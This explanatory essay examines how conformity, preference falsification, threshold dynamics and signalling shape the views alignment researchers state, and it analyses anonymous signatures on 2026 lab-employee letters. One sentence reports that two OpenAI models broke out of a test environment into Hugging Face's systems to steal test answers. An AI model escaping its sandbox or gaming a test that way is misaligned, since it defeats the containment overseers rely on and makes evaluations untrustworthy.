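# Conformity, status and social pressure on the views alignment researchers express

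## Who alignment researchers are, and how groups change what people say

Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and with noticing when they do not. Many alignment researchers entered the field because they think a very capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some of the work is experimental, such as training a model to deceive and then testing whether anyone can catch it. Some is mathematical or philosophical, and much of it depends on judgement about what companies and governments ought to do.

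Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, employ safety teams. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Non-profits such as METR, which measures what models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an untrusted model under control, are outside the labs but often work with them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than all three companies and much more pessimistic than most of the field. University groups train doctoral students, some of whom go on to the labs.

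Many alignment researchers learned about the subject before they worked in it, through two overlapping communities. The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong and focuses on reasoning well under uncertainty. Effective altruism is a movement trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and part of it came to rank AI risk above nearly everything else. A researcher who changes employers may well keep the same friends and go to the same conferences.

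People outside the field rely on what alignment researchers say about the danger of AI. Legislators ask them whether a law is urgent, students choose careers partly on their advice, and newspapers quote their "p(doom)", the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Researchers can check some narrower predictions, such as how models will behave in tests, but nobody has a track record on the central question of whether systems more capable than today's will escape human control. Since outsiders can't judge researchers by their past accuracy on that question, it matters how closely what researchers say matches what they think.

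Written statements do not show even the full range of opinion. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts carried out between March 2023 and February 2024, started from the observation that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. The interviewer asked participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. Their answers were more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven accepted some version of the standard story, in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. When asked about the community's mistakes, some named insularity and a lack of independent thought. The sample was small and informal, and nobody from MIRI was available, so it cannot show how common any view is.

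### Normative and informational influence

A group can change what a person says in two ways, through normative influence and through informational influence. Psychologists still use these terms from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. The paper defined normative influence as influence to conform with the positive expectations of another, roughly the expectations a person earns approval by meeting. It defined informational influence as influence to accept what others say as evidence about reality. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can say things he disbelieves because the people around him believe them, and he can accept an opponent's claim as true without wanting to agree with the opponent.

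Suppose a junior researcher privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and hears over lunch that everyone else on her team says 40. She might say "about 30" because 5 would sound naive. Or she might reason that her colleagues have read more than she has, and go back to her desk thinking 30 herself. Anyone at the table hears the same number either way. (Swap the figures, so that the team says 5 and she thinks 40, and the same two things can happen in the other direction.)

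The second response can be sensible. Deutsch and Gerard wrote that a man with his eyes shut might safely stake his life on what several honest witnesses unanimously report. They also suggested, without data, that a person has less reason to trust others if he thinks they find the question as hard as he does. No alignment researcher has seen a superhuman system, so by this reasoning their agreement about how one would behave deserves less deference than agreement among people looking at the same object.

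### Asch's experiments and their replication

The classic demonstration that groups change what people say uses a question with an obvious answer. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, put one male college student in a classroom with seven to nine others who posed as fellow subjects but were working with the experimenter. The experimenter showed a line and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of three other lines matched it in length. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he answered.

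Across 123 subjects, 36.8 per cent of the answers on those 12 comparisons were wrong. In a control group of 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, the figure was 0.7 per cent. The 36.8 per cent is a share of answers, so it is a mistake to quote the result as "a third of people conform", as people sometimes do. In fact, 76 per cent of subjects went along with the group at least once. Half erred on three comparisons or fewer, while 27 per cent erred on eight or more. Most answers were correct, and Asch insisted that the evidence of the lines influenced subjects more than the majority did.

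In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) varied the size of the majority. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, after which extra opponents added little. The pressure also depended heavily on unanimity. When the subject had an ally who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate. If the ally joined the majority after six comparisons, errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had one, but if he left the room for an appointment, some of the benefit lasted. The ally did not need to be right. With a dissenter who always picked a line worse than the majority's, subjects erred only 9 per cent of the time. Most subjects denied that the partner had anything to do with their independence.

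Asch tested whether these people were lying about what they saw or had changed their minds by letting 14 subjects write their answers while the majority still spoke aloud. Errors dropped to 12.5 per cent. That suggests a large part of the conformity was normative, though the group was small and the answers were not fully private, because all but one of the subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, had the same people answer both privately and aloud. Their 21 subjects, all women, judged shades of grey on a 100-point scale after hearing three other people give answers about 15 points off. Typed answers moved about 1.5 points towards the group, and spoken answers moved a further 2.8. Both kinds of influence therefore affected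 the same people, but the sample was too small to establish which was larger.

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment bears more directly on workplaces. They ran Asch's task with 101 students, over two series of comparisons in which the majority was wrong 24 times. Students who sat face to face with the others made 7.1 errors on average, and students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.9. Other students also sat behind partitions but were told that they formed a team. They made 12.5 errors, about twice as many as the students behind partitions who weren't in a team, even though the five most accurate teams were to win theatre tickets. Seven of the 15 mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the other members. The number of people is small and the team had existed for only minutes, but the result counts against the idea that a shared mission makes colleagues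 more candid.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that when face-to-face students wrote down and signed their own answer before hearing anyone else's, their errors fell from 7.1 to about 2.5.

These experiments are old and used American students, but Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, also found conformity when they repeated the line task at the University of Bern. They used five confederates and included 202 students in the final analysis. On the misleading comparisons, 33 per cent of answers conformed. When the researchers paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the share fell to 25 per cent.

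Franzen and Mader then asked the students five political questions after the confederates had all answered yes or all answered no. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the group said they should not. The gap between the two conditions averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions, but this is not the share of students who gave up an opinion, because the two majorities pushed in opposite directions. The study also compared only answers given in front of the group. Alignment researchers have usually thought about AI risk for years, while Franzen and Mader caution that their subjects may rarely have thought about the political questions before.

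Other replications have found broadly similar results. A meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which Franzen and Mader cite, found an average error rate of 25 per cent, lower than Asch's. Macmillan's *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, a psychology textbook chapter, reports that conformity has declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which 59 per cent of students conformed at least once, and students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

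How much of this carries over to alignment research is uncertain. Two findings suggest that the influence could be stronger there. In one of Asch's variations, errors rose from 26 to 57 per cent as the gap between the lines shrank from three quarters of an inch to a quarter, and Deutsch and Gerard's students erred more when they had to judge from memory. People hold their own views less firmly when the evidence is weak, and evidence about the future of AI is very weak. But the field argues in public all the time, and a researcher who doubts the prevailing view can usually find an ally online, which ought to weaken the pressure a good deal. Still, three people were enough to produce nearly the full effect in Asch's experiments, and a researcher on a team of four can face three colleagues who all agree, even when the wider field is divided.

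It is also unclear whether friendship affects conformity. At one of Asch's three colleges, the majority often included the subject's friends and acquaintances. Asch thought the students there felt the sharpest conflict, but their error rate did not differ significantly from that of students at the other two colleges. Franzen and Mader, who used strangers, still listed the effect of friendship as a question for future research.

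### Private beliefs, stated beliefs and their causes

Asch's interviews with his subjects after the experiment show that a statement alone reveals little about what the speaker believes. Some of those who yielded had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others still saw the lines correctly but could not bear to oppose the group aloud. Some subjects who did not yield came to believe that the majority was right, but kept giving their own answer because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

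A private belief is what a person thinks is true, whether or not she says it. A stated belief is what she tells a given audience she thinks, and she may tell a journalist one thing and a friend another. If she expects a bad reaction, she may censor herself, like the researcher at lunch who keeps her 5 per cent to herself. Or she may say 30 when she thinks 5, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Anyone with a busy job and no wish to argue is much more often tempted to stay silent than to say something false, and silence has innocent explanations that a false statement lacks. But if enough people stay silent, a whole group can be mistaken about what its members think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

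It is also hard to tell from outside whether someone changed their mind because of pressure or persuasion. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, compared people who discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes with people who only read information against their initial view. According to Franzen and Mader's summary, 38 per cent of the first group changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of the second. The difference may come partly from a wish to fit in, and partly from live discussion providing better arguments or answers to a person's particular objections. Alignment researchers spend much of their working lives in such discussions, so a newcomer whose views move towards her colleagues' may just be learning. Not every such shift is groupthink, Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive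 group's striving for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives.

Pay and equity are a separate influence. A researcher whose shares gain value when her employer does well has a financial reason to play down the danger, which is discussed here only where it can't be separated from the social reasons. The Swiss students became more independent when they were paid a franc for each correct answer, whereas the theatre tickets, which a whole team would win or lose together, went with twice as many errors. Company stock looks more like the tickets, because it is a financial stake that also ties colleagues to one another.

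Evidence of social influence doesn't show whether the researchers are right. Most people believe that germs cause disease because a teacher told them so, and germs do cause disease. Asch's majority answered correctly on six of the 18 comparisons, and a subject who copied it blindly would have got all six right. If someone holds a view because her friends hold it, that explains why she believes it but doesn't change the arguments for or against it. This applies equally to researchers who expect catastrophe and those who find such talk overblown, since friends can influence both.

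A social cause can make a person's agreement weaker evidence. If forty researchers each worked through the problem and came out near the same probability, an outsider has something like forty separate estimates. If thirty-nine of them took the number from the fortieth, the outsider has little more than one estimate, though it may still be correct.

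## Why people state views they do not hold

Most people dislike saying things they think are false, so giving in to normative influence is usually unpleasant. Timur Kuran built a model of when people will do it anyway. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, summarises the version in Kuran's 1995 book, in which a person deciding what to say weighs three kinds of utility, the economist's word for whatever someone values. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome, and is highest if the group chooses what the person actually wants. Expressive utility comes from speaking one's mind. Reputational utility comes from how other people respond to the statement, whatever the group chooses.

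In Rasmusen's example, a person's true preference is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, but declaring 70 would get the best response from everyone else. If he cares little about his reputation, he may say 30. If he thinks he can't affect the outcome and doesn't much mind misrepresenting himself, he may say 70. Most likely he will say something in between. A p(doom) is a number on the same kind of scale, and a researcher who believes 30 per cent but says 20 may not notice that she is lying, because the difference is so small.

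An earlier and more formal paper about revolutions, Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, leaves the outcome out altogether. One citizen's support barely changes who governs, so he takes the government as given and considers only what his own statement will do for him or cost him. If x is the position he holds privately and y the one he states, both between 0 and 1, then stating y is worth

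V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

In Kuran's model, R is a person's reputational utility. It grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side, because they give one another company, support and a sense of importance. Someone who stands between the two sides gets no reputational utility, which Kuran admits is an extreme simplification. N is the utility of integrity, which is highest when a person says exactly what they believe.

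In an invented example, a researcher must say publicly whether a risk is high or low. She gets 10 points of reputation multiplied by the share of her colleagues who publicly take the same side, plus up to 6 points for honesty. If she is certain that the risk is high and nobody else says so, saying "high" gets her 6 points and saying "low" gets her 10, so she says "low". Once more than a fifth of her colleagues say "high", she gets more points by saying it too. A colleague who is privately undecided switches at a half, and one who is certain that the risk is low says "high" once more than four fifths of the others do.

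With these numbers, everyone in a department could be privately certain that the risk is high and still say it is low, and nobody would gain by being the first to say otherwise. An undecided researcher also does worse by being honest, since she gets 6 points for admitting she is undecided and at least 8 for joining the larger camp.

Ignoring a speaker's effect on the outcome makes sense when the speaker is one citizen among millions, but less so in a small field whose leading members brief legislators. Rasmusen points out that people in small groups know a speech or a vote may decide the matter, and that they might exaggerate or conceal how extreme their views are in order to influence it. A researcher who cared only about preventing a catastrophe could therefore still misstate her p(doom). Rasmusen also complains that the book never fully incorporates informational influence, in which people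 conform because they trust other people's judgement. The 1989 paper leaves this out too, because it treats private preferences as fixed.

### False statements, silence and misread groups

Kuran models preference falsification. *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (Loury, 1994) is more about people who broadly share their community's beliefs but keep quiet about the parts they doubt because they fear ostracism.

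*Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993) found that Princeton students tended to think the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking than they were. Students can't, on average, be less comfortable than the average student, so many of them had misjudged the others.

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann used the term "spiral of silence" for a process that can lead a group to misjudge what its members think. In her account, people fear isolation and watch which opinions are gaining support. Those who think their own opinion is losing support speak less, which makes it seem less common than it is, and then more of the people who hold it go quiet.

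People can also falsify their views without misreading one another. In some offices, everyone repeats the boss's line and knows that the others are only repeating it too. Publishing the results of an anonymous poll could quickly end a case of pluralistic ignorance, but it would do little in these offices, where people already know what their colleagues think and are afraid of the boss.

### A hundred people and one threshold

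In the invented example above, each researcher needs a certain share of her colleagues to say "high" before she will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) calls this share a threshold. Granovetter mostly wrote about riots, but he meant the model to cover any choice between two actions whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others act, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture. Thresholds depend on people's circumstances as well as their opinions. For example, Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher strike thresholds than tenured ones.

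Suppose 100 researchers all doubt a view that their field appears to share. One will say so even if nobody else does, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to one who will speak only after the other 99. The first speaks, then the second, then the third, until all 100 have spoken. But if the second researcher were slightly more cautious and waited for two people instead of one, nobody would be willing to speak second, and the first would be the only dissenter.

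The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but an outsider would describe the first group as a field in revolt and the second as one in agreement apart from one crank. Researchers' willingness to speak is also a poor predictor of how many will. If all 100 had a threshold of 1, each would need only one other person to speak first, but all of them would stay silent because nobody would start.

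Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but Granovetter found similar fragility when thresholds followed a bell curve. He fixed the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied only the spread, measured by the standard deviation. As the spread increased, the number of people who ended up rioting rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

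Chance also affects how many people act. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spaced thresholds, 37 per cent will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 per cent will contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1. At most one person therefore acts in just over half of the crowds. By the same reasoning, two research teams that hired from the same pool could differ greatly in how openly they argue, even if their culture and management were the same.

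Granovetter also considered crowds in which friends count for twice as much as strangers. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent would normally hold back if 48 people out of 100 had joined. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd and 15 of them have joined, the proportion he perceives is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins. Friends who hold back also count double. In computer simulations of the evenly spaced crowd, friendships usually stopped the riot from spreading to everyone, and for most of the settings he tried, the most common result fell from 100 rioters to one. In the crowd that had produced only one rioter without friendships, adding them rarely brought the total above five or ten.

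Real people don't follow their thresholds as exactly as people in these models do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the result less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so easier to predict. This may be because a chance act can bridge a gap in the thresholds. In the stalled group of 100, if one of the cautious members loses her temper and speaks out, two people have now spoken, which is enough for the colleagues with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow. Alignment researchers blog and argue a lot, so a single gap like this is unlikely to last long among them.

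### Why hidden dissent is hard to count

Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977 the CIA concluded in a study that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the movement against the Shah, privately told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. The Shah went into exile in January 1979. On Kuran's account, Iranians who wanted change had been hiding it from one another as well as from the government, so nobody could tell how many of them there were.

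Private opinion can change a great deal without any visible sign. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately wants complete change, yet public support for the government remains unanimous because none of them will be the first to oppose it. If people came to expect that more than 15 per cent would side with the opposition, everyone would eventually switch. Kuran proposed measuring a society's revolutionary potential as the size of the possible shift minus the size of the push needed to start it, which here is 1 minus 0.15, or 0.85. But calculating this for a real society would require knowing the thresholds and private preferences that people are hiding.

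Counting dissenters after they speak up doesn't show how many really disagree either. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) points out that joining a riot does not show that a person wants a new government, because he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, the last of the 100 researchers to speak had waited for 99 others, so she may have joined in because of the same social pressure that had kept her quiet.

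Kuran's model is weak as evidence because it fits a quiet country full of secret rebels about as well as one full of contented people, and the cases he examines most closely are revolutions that happened. By itself, the model gives no reason to think that alignment researchers are hiding anything, but it does give a reason not to treat any public agreement among them as proof that they aren't.

### What a statement reveals about the speaker

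Rasmusen also complained that Kuran neglects the question of why other people care what someone prefers. Loury, another economist, argues that listeners want to know whether a speaker shares their aims, because someone who does is less likely to mislead them, and what a person says is often the best evidence they have. In his account, the people most faithful to a community's values are generally also those who most want to stay in good standing, and the community shuts out people who say offensive things. A faithful member therefore has more to lose by saying something offensive, so a listener who hears someone do so can reasonably think the speaker less likely to be faithful.

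Suppose a community has 1,000 members, of whom 900 share its values and 100 do not. At first, 180 of the 900 and 60 of the 100 voice a particular doubt, so someone who voices it has a 25 per cent chance of not sharing the community's values. Then the community starts shunning doubters. Only 18 of the 900 still speak, but 50 of the 100 do, because they mind the shunning less. The chance rises to 74 per cent. Suspicion of doubters is now much more accurate, which gives doubters who share the community's values even more reason to keep quiet. *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, a later essay by Loury, describes public discourse as subject to coordination failure. Everyone might prefer a franker convention, but whoever speaks frankly first is still judged by the old one.

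One of Loury's examples is the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The most visible people arguing that sanctions would hurt black South Africans were members of the apartheid government, so a university president who raised the same worry sounded like an ally of apartheid. Loury thinks most of the administrators who had doubts did not voice them for fear of being seen that way.

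But Loury also reports that American activists did not take Helen Suzman seriously when she opposed sanctions, though she had spent her life fighting apartheid. On his theory, her argument should have got a hearing, because anyone who knew her record had little left to infer about her values. He concedes that the theory doesn't exactly fit another of his cases either, that of a West German politician who lost his post in 1988 over a speech about the Nazi years despite his record as a fierce anti-Nazi. Communities seem to punish some statements even when they have no doubts about the speaker.

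Signalling can also drive moderates out of a debate. If the people who talk most about a subject hold extreme views, moderates who don't want to be mistaken for extremists stay quiet, and the debate becomes more polarised than people's actual opinions. A researcher with a p(doom) of 10 per cent might well stay out of an argument between people who say 99 per cent and people who say 0.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, turned part of this argument into a formal model and showed that a speaker may distort her advice even if she doesn't care about being liked. An adviser has good but fallible information about which of two answers, 0 or 1, is correct. The decision-maker she advises shares her goals, but he thinks she may be a biased adviser who always wants him to lean towards 1. He will later ask her about another question. Whenever advice carries any information in the first round,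 biased advisers say 1 more often than honest ones, so saying 1 damages her reputation even if 1 turns out to be correct, and saying 0 improves it even if 0 turns out to be wrong. If she wants him to listen next time, she has a reason to say 0 when her information points to 1.

In the final round of Morris's model, the adviser has no reputation left to protect, and an honest one tells the truth. Suppose her information is right 90 per cent of the time, the answers 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, and the decision-maker thinks there is an even chance that she is biased towards 1. By Morris's formula, hearing 1 raises his confidence in 1 from 50 to only 63 per cent, whereas it would rise to 90 if he trusted her completely. Hearing 0 makes him 90 per cent confident in 0, because a biased adviser would never say 0.

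In the earlier round, an honest adviser who cares enough about her future influence conveys nothing, and the decision-maker ignores her, which hurts him as much as her. Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and can help the decision-maker spot them. Morris found that these benefits could be larger or smaller than the loss of candour, depending on the numbers.

In alignment research, the direction of this effect depends on which bias the listener suspects. If an official thinks safety researchers exaggerate, an honest researcher has a reason to understate the risk. If a journalist thinks lab employees protect their companies, an honest employee has a reason to overstate it. Researchers may also worry about seeming ill informed. Morris cites earlier work by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers who want a reputation for being smart sometimes say what others expect.

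### How a listener should discount

Suppose a researcher will say only that the risk is "low" or "high". If she believes it is low, she says "low" 95 per cent of the time and "high" the other 5 per cent, perhaps through carelessness. Without any pressure, a researcher who believes the risk is high is just as reliable. Someone who believes the risk is low is then 19 times as likely to say "low" as someone who believes it is high (95 divided by 5). A listener who hears "low" should multiply his odds that the speaker believes it by this figure, called the likelihood ratio. If he began with even odds, they are now 19 to 1, so he can be 95 per cent confident that she believes the risk is low.

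Now suppose that pressure leads researchers who believe the risk is high to say "low" half the time. The ratio for "low" drops to 95 divided by 50, or 1.9, and the same listener is only 66 per cent confident that a researcher who says "low" believes it. The answer "high" loses much less of its value as evidence, because half of those who believe the risk is high still say so, against 5 per cent of those who don't. That gives a ratio of 10 and a confidence of 91 per cent.

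With a ratio of 1.9, "low" is weak evidence that the speaker thinks the risk is low, not a sign that they secretly think it is high. But even a researcher who sincerely believes the risk is low can't make the listener more than 66 per cent confident of that belief by saying so, because others say "low" to hide their belief that the risk is high. If the pressure became so strong that people who believed the risk was high said "low" 95 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would learn nothing from the word, as in Morris's breakdown.

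The same arithmetic applies to surveys. If 30 per cent of researchers say the risk is high, and this pressure leads half of those who believe it to hide their view, then about 56 per cent believe it. Out of 100 researchers, 28 of those 56 say so, and about two of the other 44 say so by mistake. But if only a fifth of those who believe it hide their view, the figure is about 33 per cent. The survey alone therefore can't show whether most of the field privately thinks the risk is high, because it doesn't measure how often people hide that view.

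A refusal to comment can also be evidence of what a researcher thinks. If researchers who think the risk is high refuse to comment 60 per cent of the time, and the others refuse 20 per cent of the time, then a refusal triples the odds that a researcher thinks the risk is high.

### Audiences that want different answers

A researcher may face officials who prefer to hear "low" and friends who prefer to hear "high". If her friends press her as strongly as the officials do, the ratios are reversed among friends, where "high" has a ratio of only 1.9 and "low" has a ratio of 10. A listener therefore needs to know who was in the room to judge how much weight to give her statement.

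If she says "low" to the officials and "high" to her friends, someone who hears both statements learns nothing about what she believes, because the two ratios cancel. If she says "high" to both, the listener can multiply 10 by 1.9 to get 19, the same ratio as for a single statement made under no pressure. The same is true if she says "low" to both. This calculation works only if she decides afresh what to say each time. A researcher who worries about being caught in a contradiction may repeat her first answer whatever she believes, so consistent statements are weaker evidence of her belief when both are on the record.

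Opposite pressures on different people don't fully cancel out. Suppose half the field answers a survey with officials in mind and the other half with friends in mind. If 20 per cent of researchers believe the risk is high, about 37 per cent will say so, and if 80 per cent believe it, about 64 per cent will say so. The field looks more evenly divided than it is, and the survey is accurate only if opinion is evenly split.

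A blog post reaches friends, employers and officials at once, so its author can't give each of them a different answer. Loury concluded that honest moral discussion can become impossible when the risk of upsetting some part of the audience is too great, and that people should expect euphemism and platitude instead. For example, a researcher with a p(doom) of 2 per cent and one with a p(doom) of 60 per cent could both write that AI poses serious risks which deserve attention, and upset hardly anyone.

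## Evidence that researchers hide their views

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement mild enough for people with very different views of the danger to sign. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" this work, which in practice means being able to slow every company down at once.

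Some employees signed by name and others anonymously, so the list gives a rough count of the people who supported the statement but preferred not to be named.

### The anonymous signatories

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), GitHub user akrolsmir's plain-text copy of the list from launch day, has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 (about 24 per cent) appear only as "Anonymous" with an employer's name. Sorting them by employer gives the following shares.

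| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

The shares are for launch day only. The total on the letter's site soon reached 1,171, and the software developer Simon Willison gave a figure of 1,324.

Some of the other 867 are hard to identify, since at least six appear under a single name or a pseudonym. One is Roon, an OpenAI employee. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes him saying that he signed with his real name and the organisers thought "roon" would be cooler. Many signatories are not alignment researchers, or researchers at all. They include recruiters, sales staff and a lawyer.

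Anthropic employees who signed the letter were hardly defying their employer. The company endorsed it, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and several co-founders signed by name. OpenAI endorsed it too, and its chief scientist signed. Yet 186 people at these two companies withheld their names, so fear of their employers may not explain why many of the 267 did.

An anonymous signature doesn't show why someone withheld their name. Some anonymous signatories may have signed before they knew that their bosses would. Others may have been thinking of an audience outside the company. An OpenAI employee who did sign by name wrote that "my accelerationist followers", meaning people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, wouldn't like the letter. A signatory might also worry about a future employer or a visa, or just dislike having their name on a public list.

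Comparing the companies doesn't establish why signatories stayed anonymous. If disapproval from the top were the main reason, Meta should have had a high anonymous share. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day the letter came out that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". But Meta's anonymous share was the same as OpenAI's. Google's was about twice as high, a gap far too wide to be chance, and Google was not one of the two companies that endorsed the letter.

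The list leaves out anyone who was too cautious to sign even anonymously. The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. He took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. His staff figure for Google seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, so the true rate at DeepMind is probably lower. Trask gave no figure for Meta, where only 62 people had signed. If Meta's nervous employees didn't sign at all and only the bold ones did, the share of its signatories who were anonymous would be low even if many employees were afraid.

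The 24 per cent of signatories who stayed anonymous can't be used as an estimate of the share of researchers who hide their views, because it leaves out everyone who didn't sign. Suppose that 3,000 lab employees knew about the letter and agreed with it. The 867 who signed by name would be 29 per cent of them. The other 71 per cent would be the 267 who signed anonymously and 1,866 who didn't sign, some out of fear and some because they were busy or don't sign letters. The share who withheld their names out of caution could then be anywhere from almost nothing to 71 per cent.

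In one respect, an anonymous signature is better evidence of what the signatory believes than a named one. Once a chief executive has signed, an employee might add her name to look like a good colleague, whatever she thinks. An anonymous signatory can't improve her reputation by signing. It is fairly safe to assume that the 267 agreed with the statement, provided the organisers checked that they were real employees.

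### Two other letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs, some of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to the website AI for Less Suffering, they asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns, and support a culture in which staff could criticise their employer to regulators and the public. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

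These signatories were complaining about the risks of speaking out, and they addressed the companies that could retaliate against them. Fear of an employer is therefore a much likelier explanation for anonymity here than in a letter that the employers endorsed. Their demands are evidence that some lab staff expected retaliation. But these 13 people chose to organise a protest about the issue, so their letter can't show how many of their colleagues felt the same.

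The growth from 13 signatories to 1,134 is also not a reliable measure of falling fear. The later letter asked a good deal of the government and nothing of the companies. It also followed an alarming event. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This may have given people who had never been afraid to speak more reason to do so.

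Employees could also sign the February 2026 letter *We Will Not Be Divided* anonymously. If organisers now offer this option routinely, it is weak evidence of how frightened they think people are. It would help to compare the share of anonymous signatures on letters that the same employees could sign, some supporting their company's position and some opposing it.

### What the signatories believe

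The signatories held a wide range of opinions that the shared text does not show, but 70 of them had added comments by launch day. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. A manager at Anthropic wrote that trying to build something smarter than humans, with no known way to control it, was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". But another Anthropic employee, Jeremy Hadfield, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, and a data scientist at Meta thought that good outcomes were most likely.

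The comments are also evidence against the idea that lab employees can't say what they think. The people who wrote the bluntest ones gave their names. One Google employee worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" which make a catastrophe more likely. But only 6 per cent of signatories commented, and those with something awkward to say were the most likely to leave the box empty.

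Nolan called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. In thezvi's view, the vagueness was deliberate, so that people could sign without endorsing any particular account of the danger, and he approved of it. Nate Soares of MIRI disapproved because he thought readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean the security problems AI companies already have, while many signatories would mean that a future AI could replace humanity. He inferred this from the wording, and the comments only partly support him, since some signatories did seem to mean the existing security problems. Still, someone who thinks extinction is likely could sincerely sign every sentence of the statement.

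Some signatories hoped the letter would correct a misunderstanding about what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in the labs, and in China and the United States, saw that everyone else also wanted to slow down. Both comments suggest that agreement was wider than people realised, though neither man offered a measurement. The letter was a weak test of this, because it showed that about 4 per cent of staff at three companies supported a cautious request, and readers might have found that figure higher or lower than they expected.

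### What colleagues say in private

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, made a much more direct claim in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Six weeks before he quit in protest, Coxon had signed the July letter by name alongside Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, and nothing on the list of signatories distinguished the two.

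Coxon described a gap between what the same people say to two audiences, which is the right kind of evidence for whether researchers hide their views. But this is one man's report of conversations, he did not say who took part, and he had left because he thought the companies were behaving recklessly. He also relied on the word "could", which someone might honestly use whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

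His colleagues' reaction gives the claim some support. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), which drew on interviews with a dozen employees across the companies, described messages in a group chat of Anthropic workers. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". People at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels and encrypted chats, and at private dinners.

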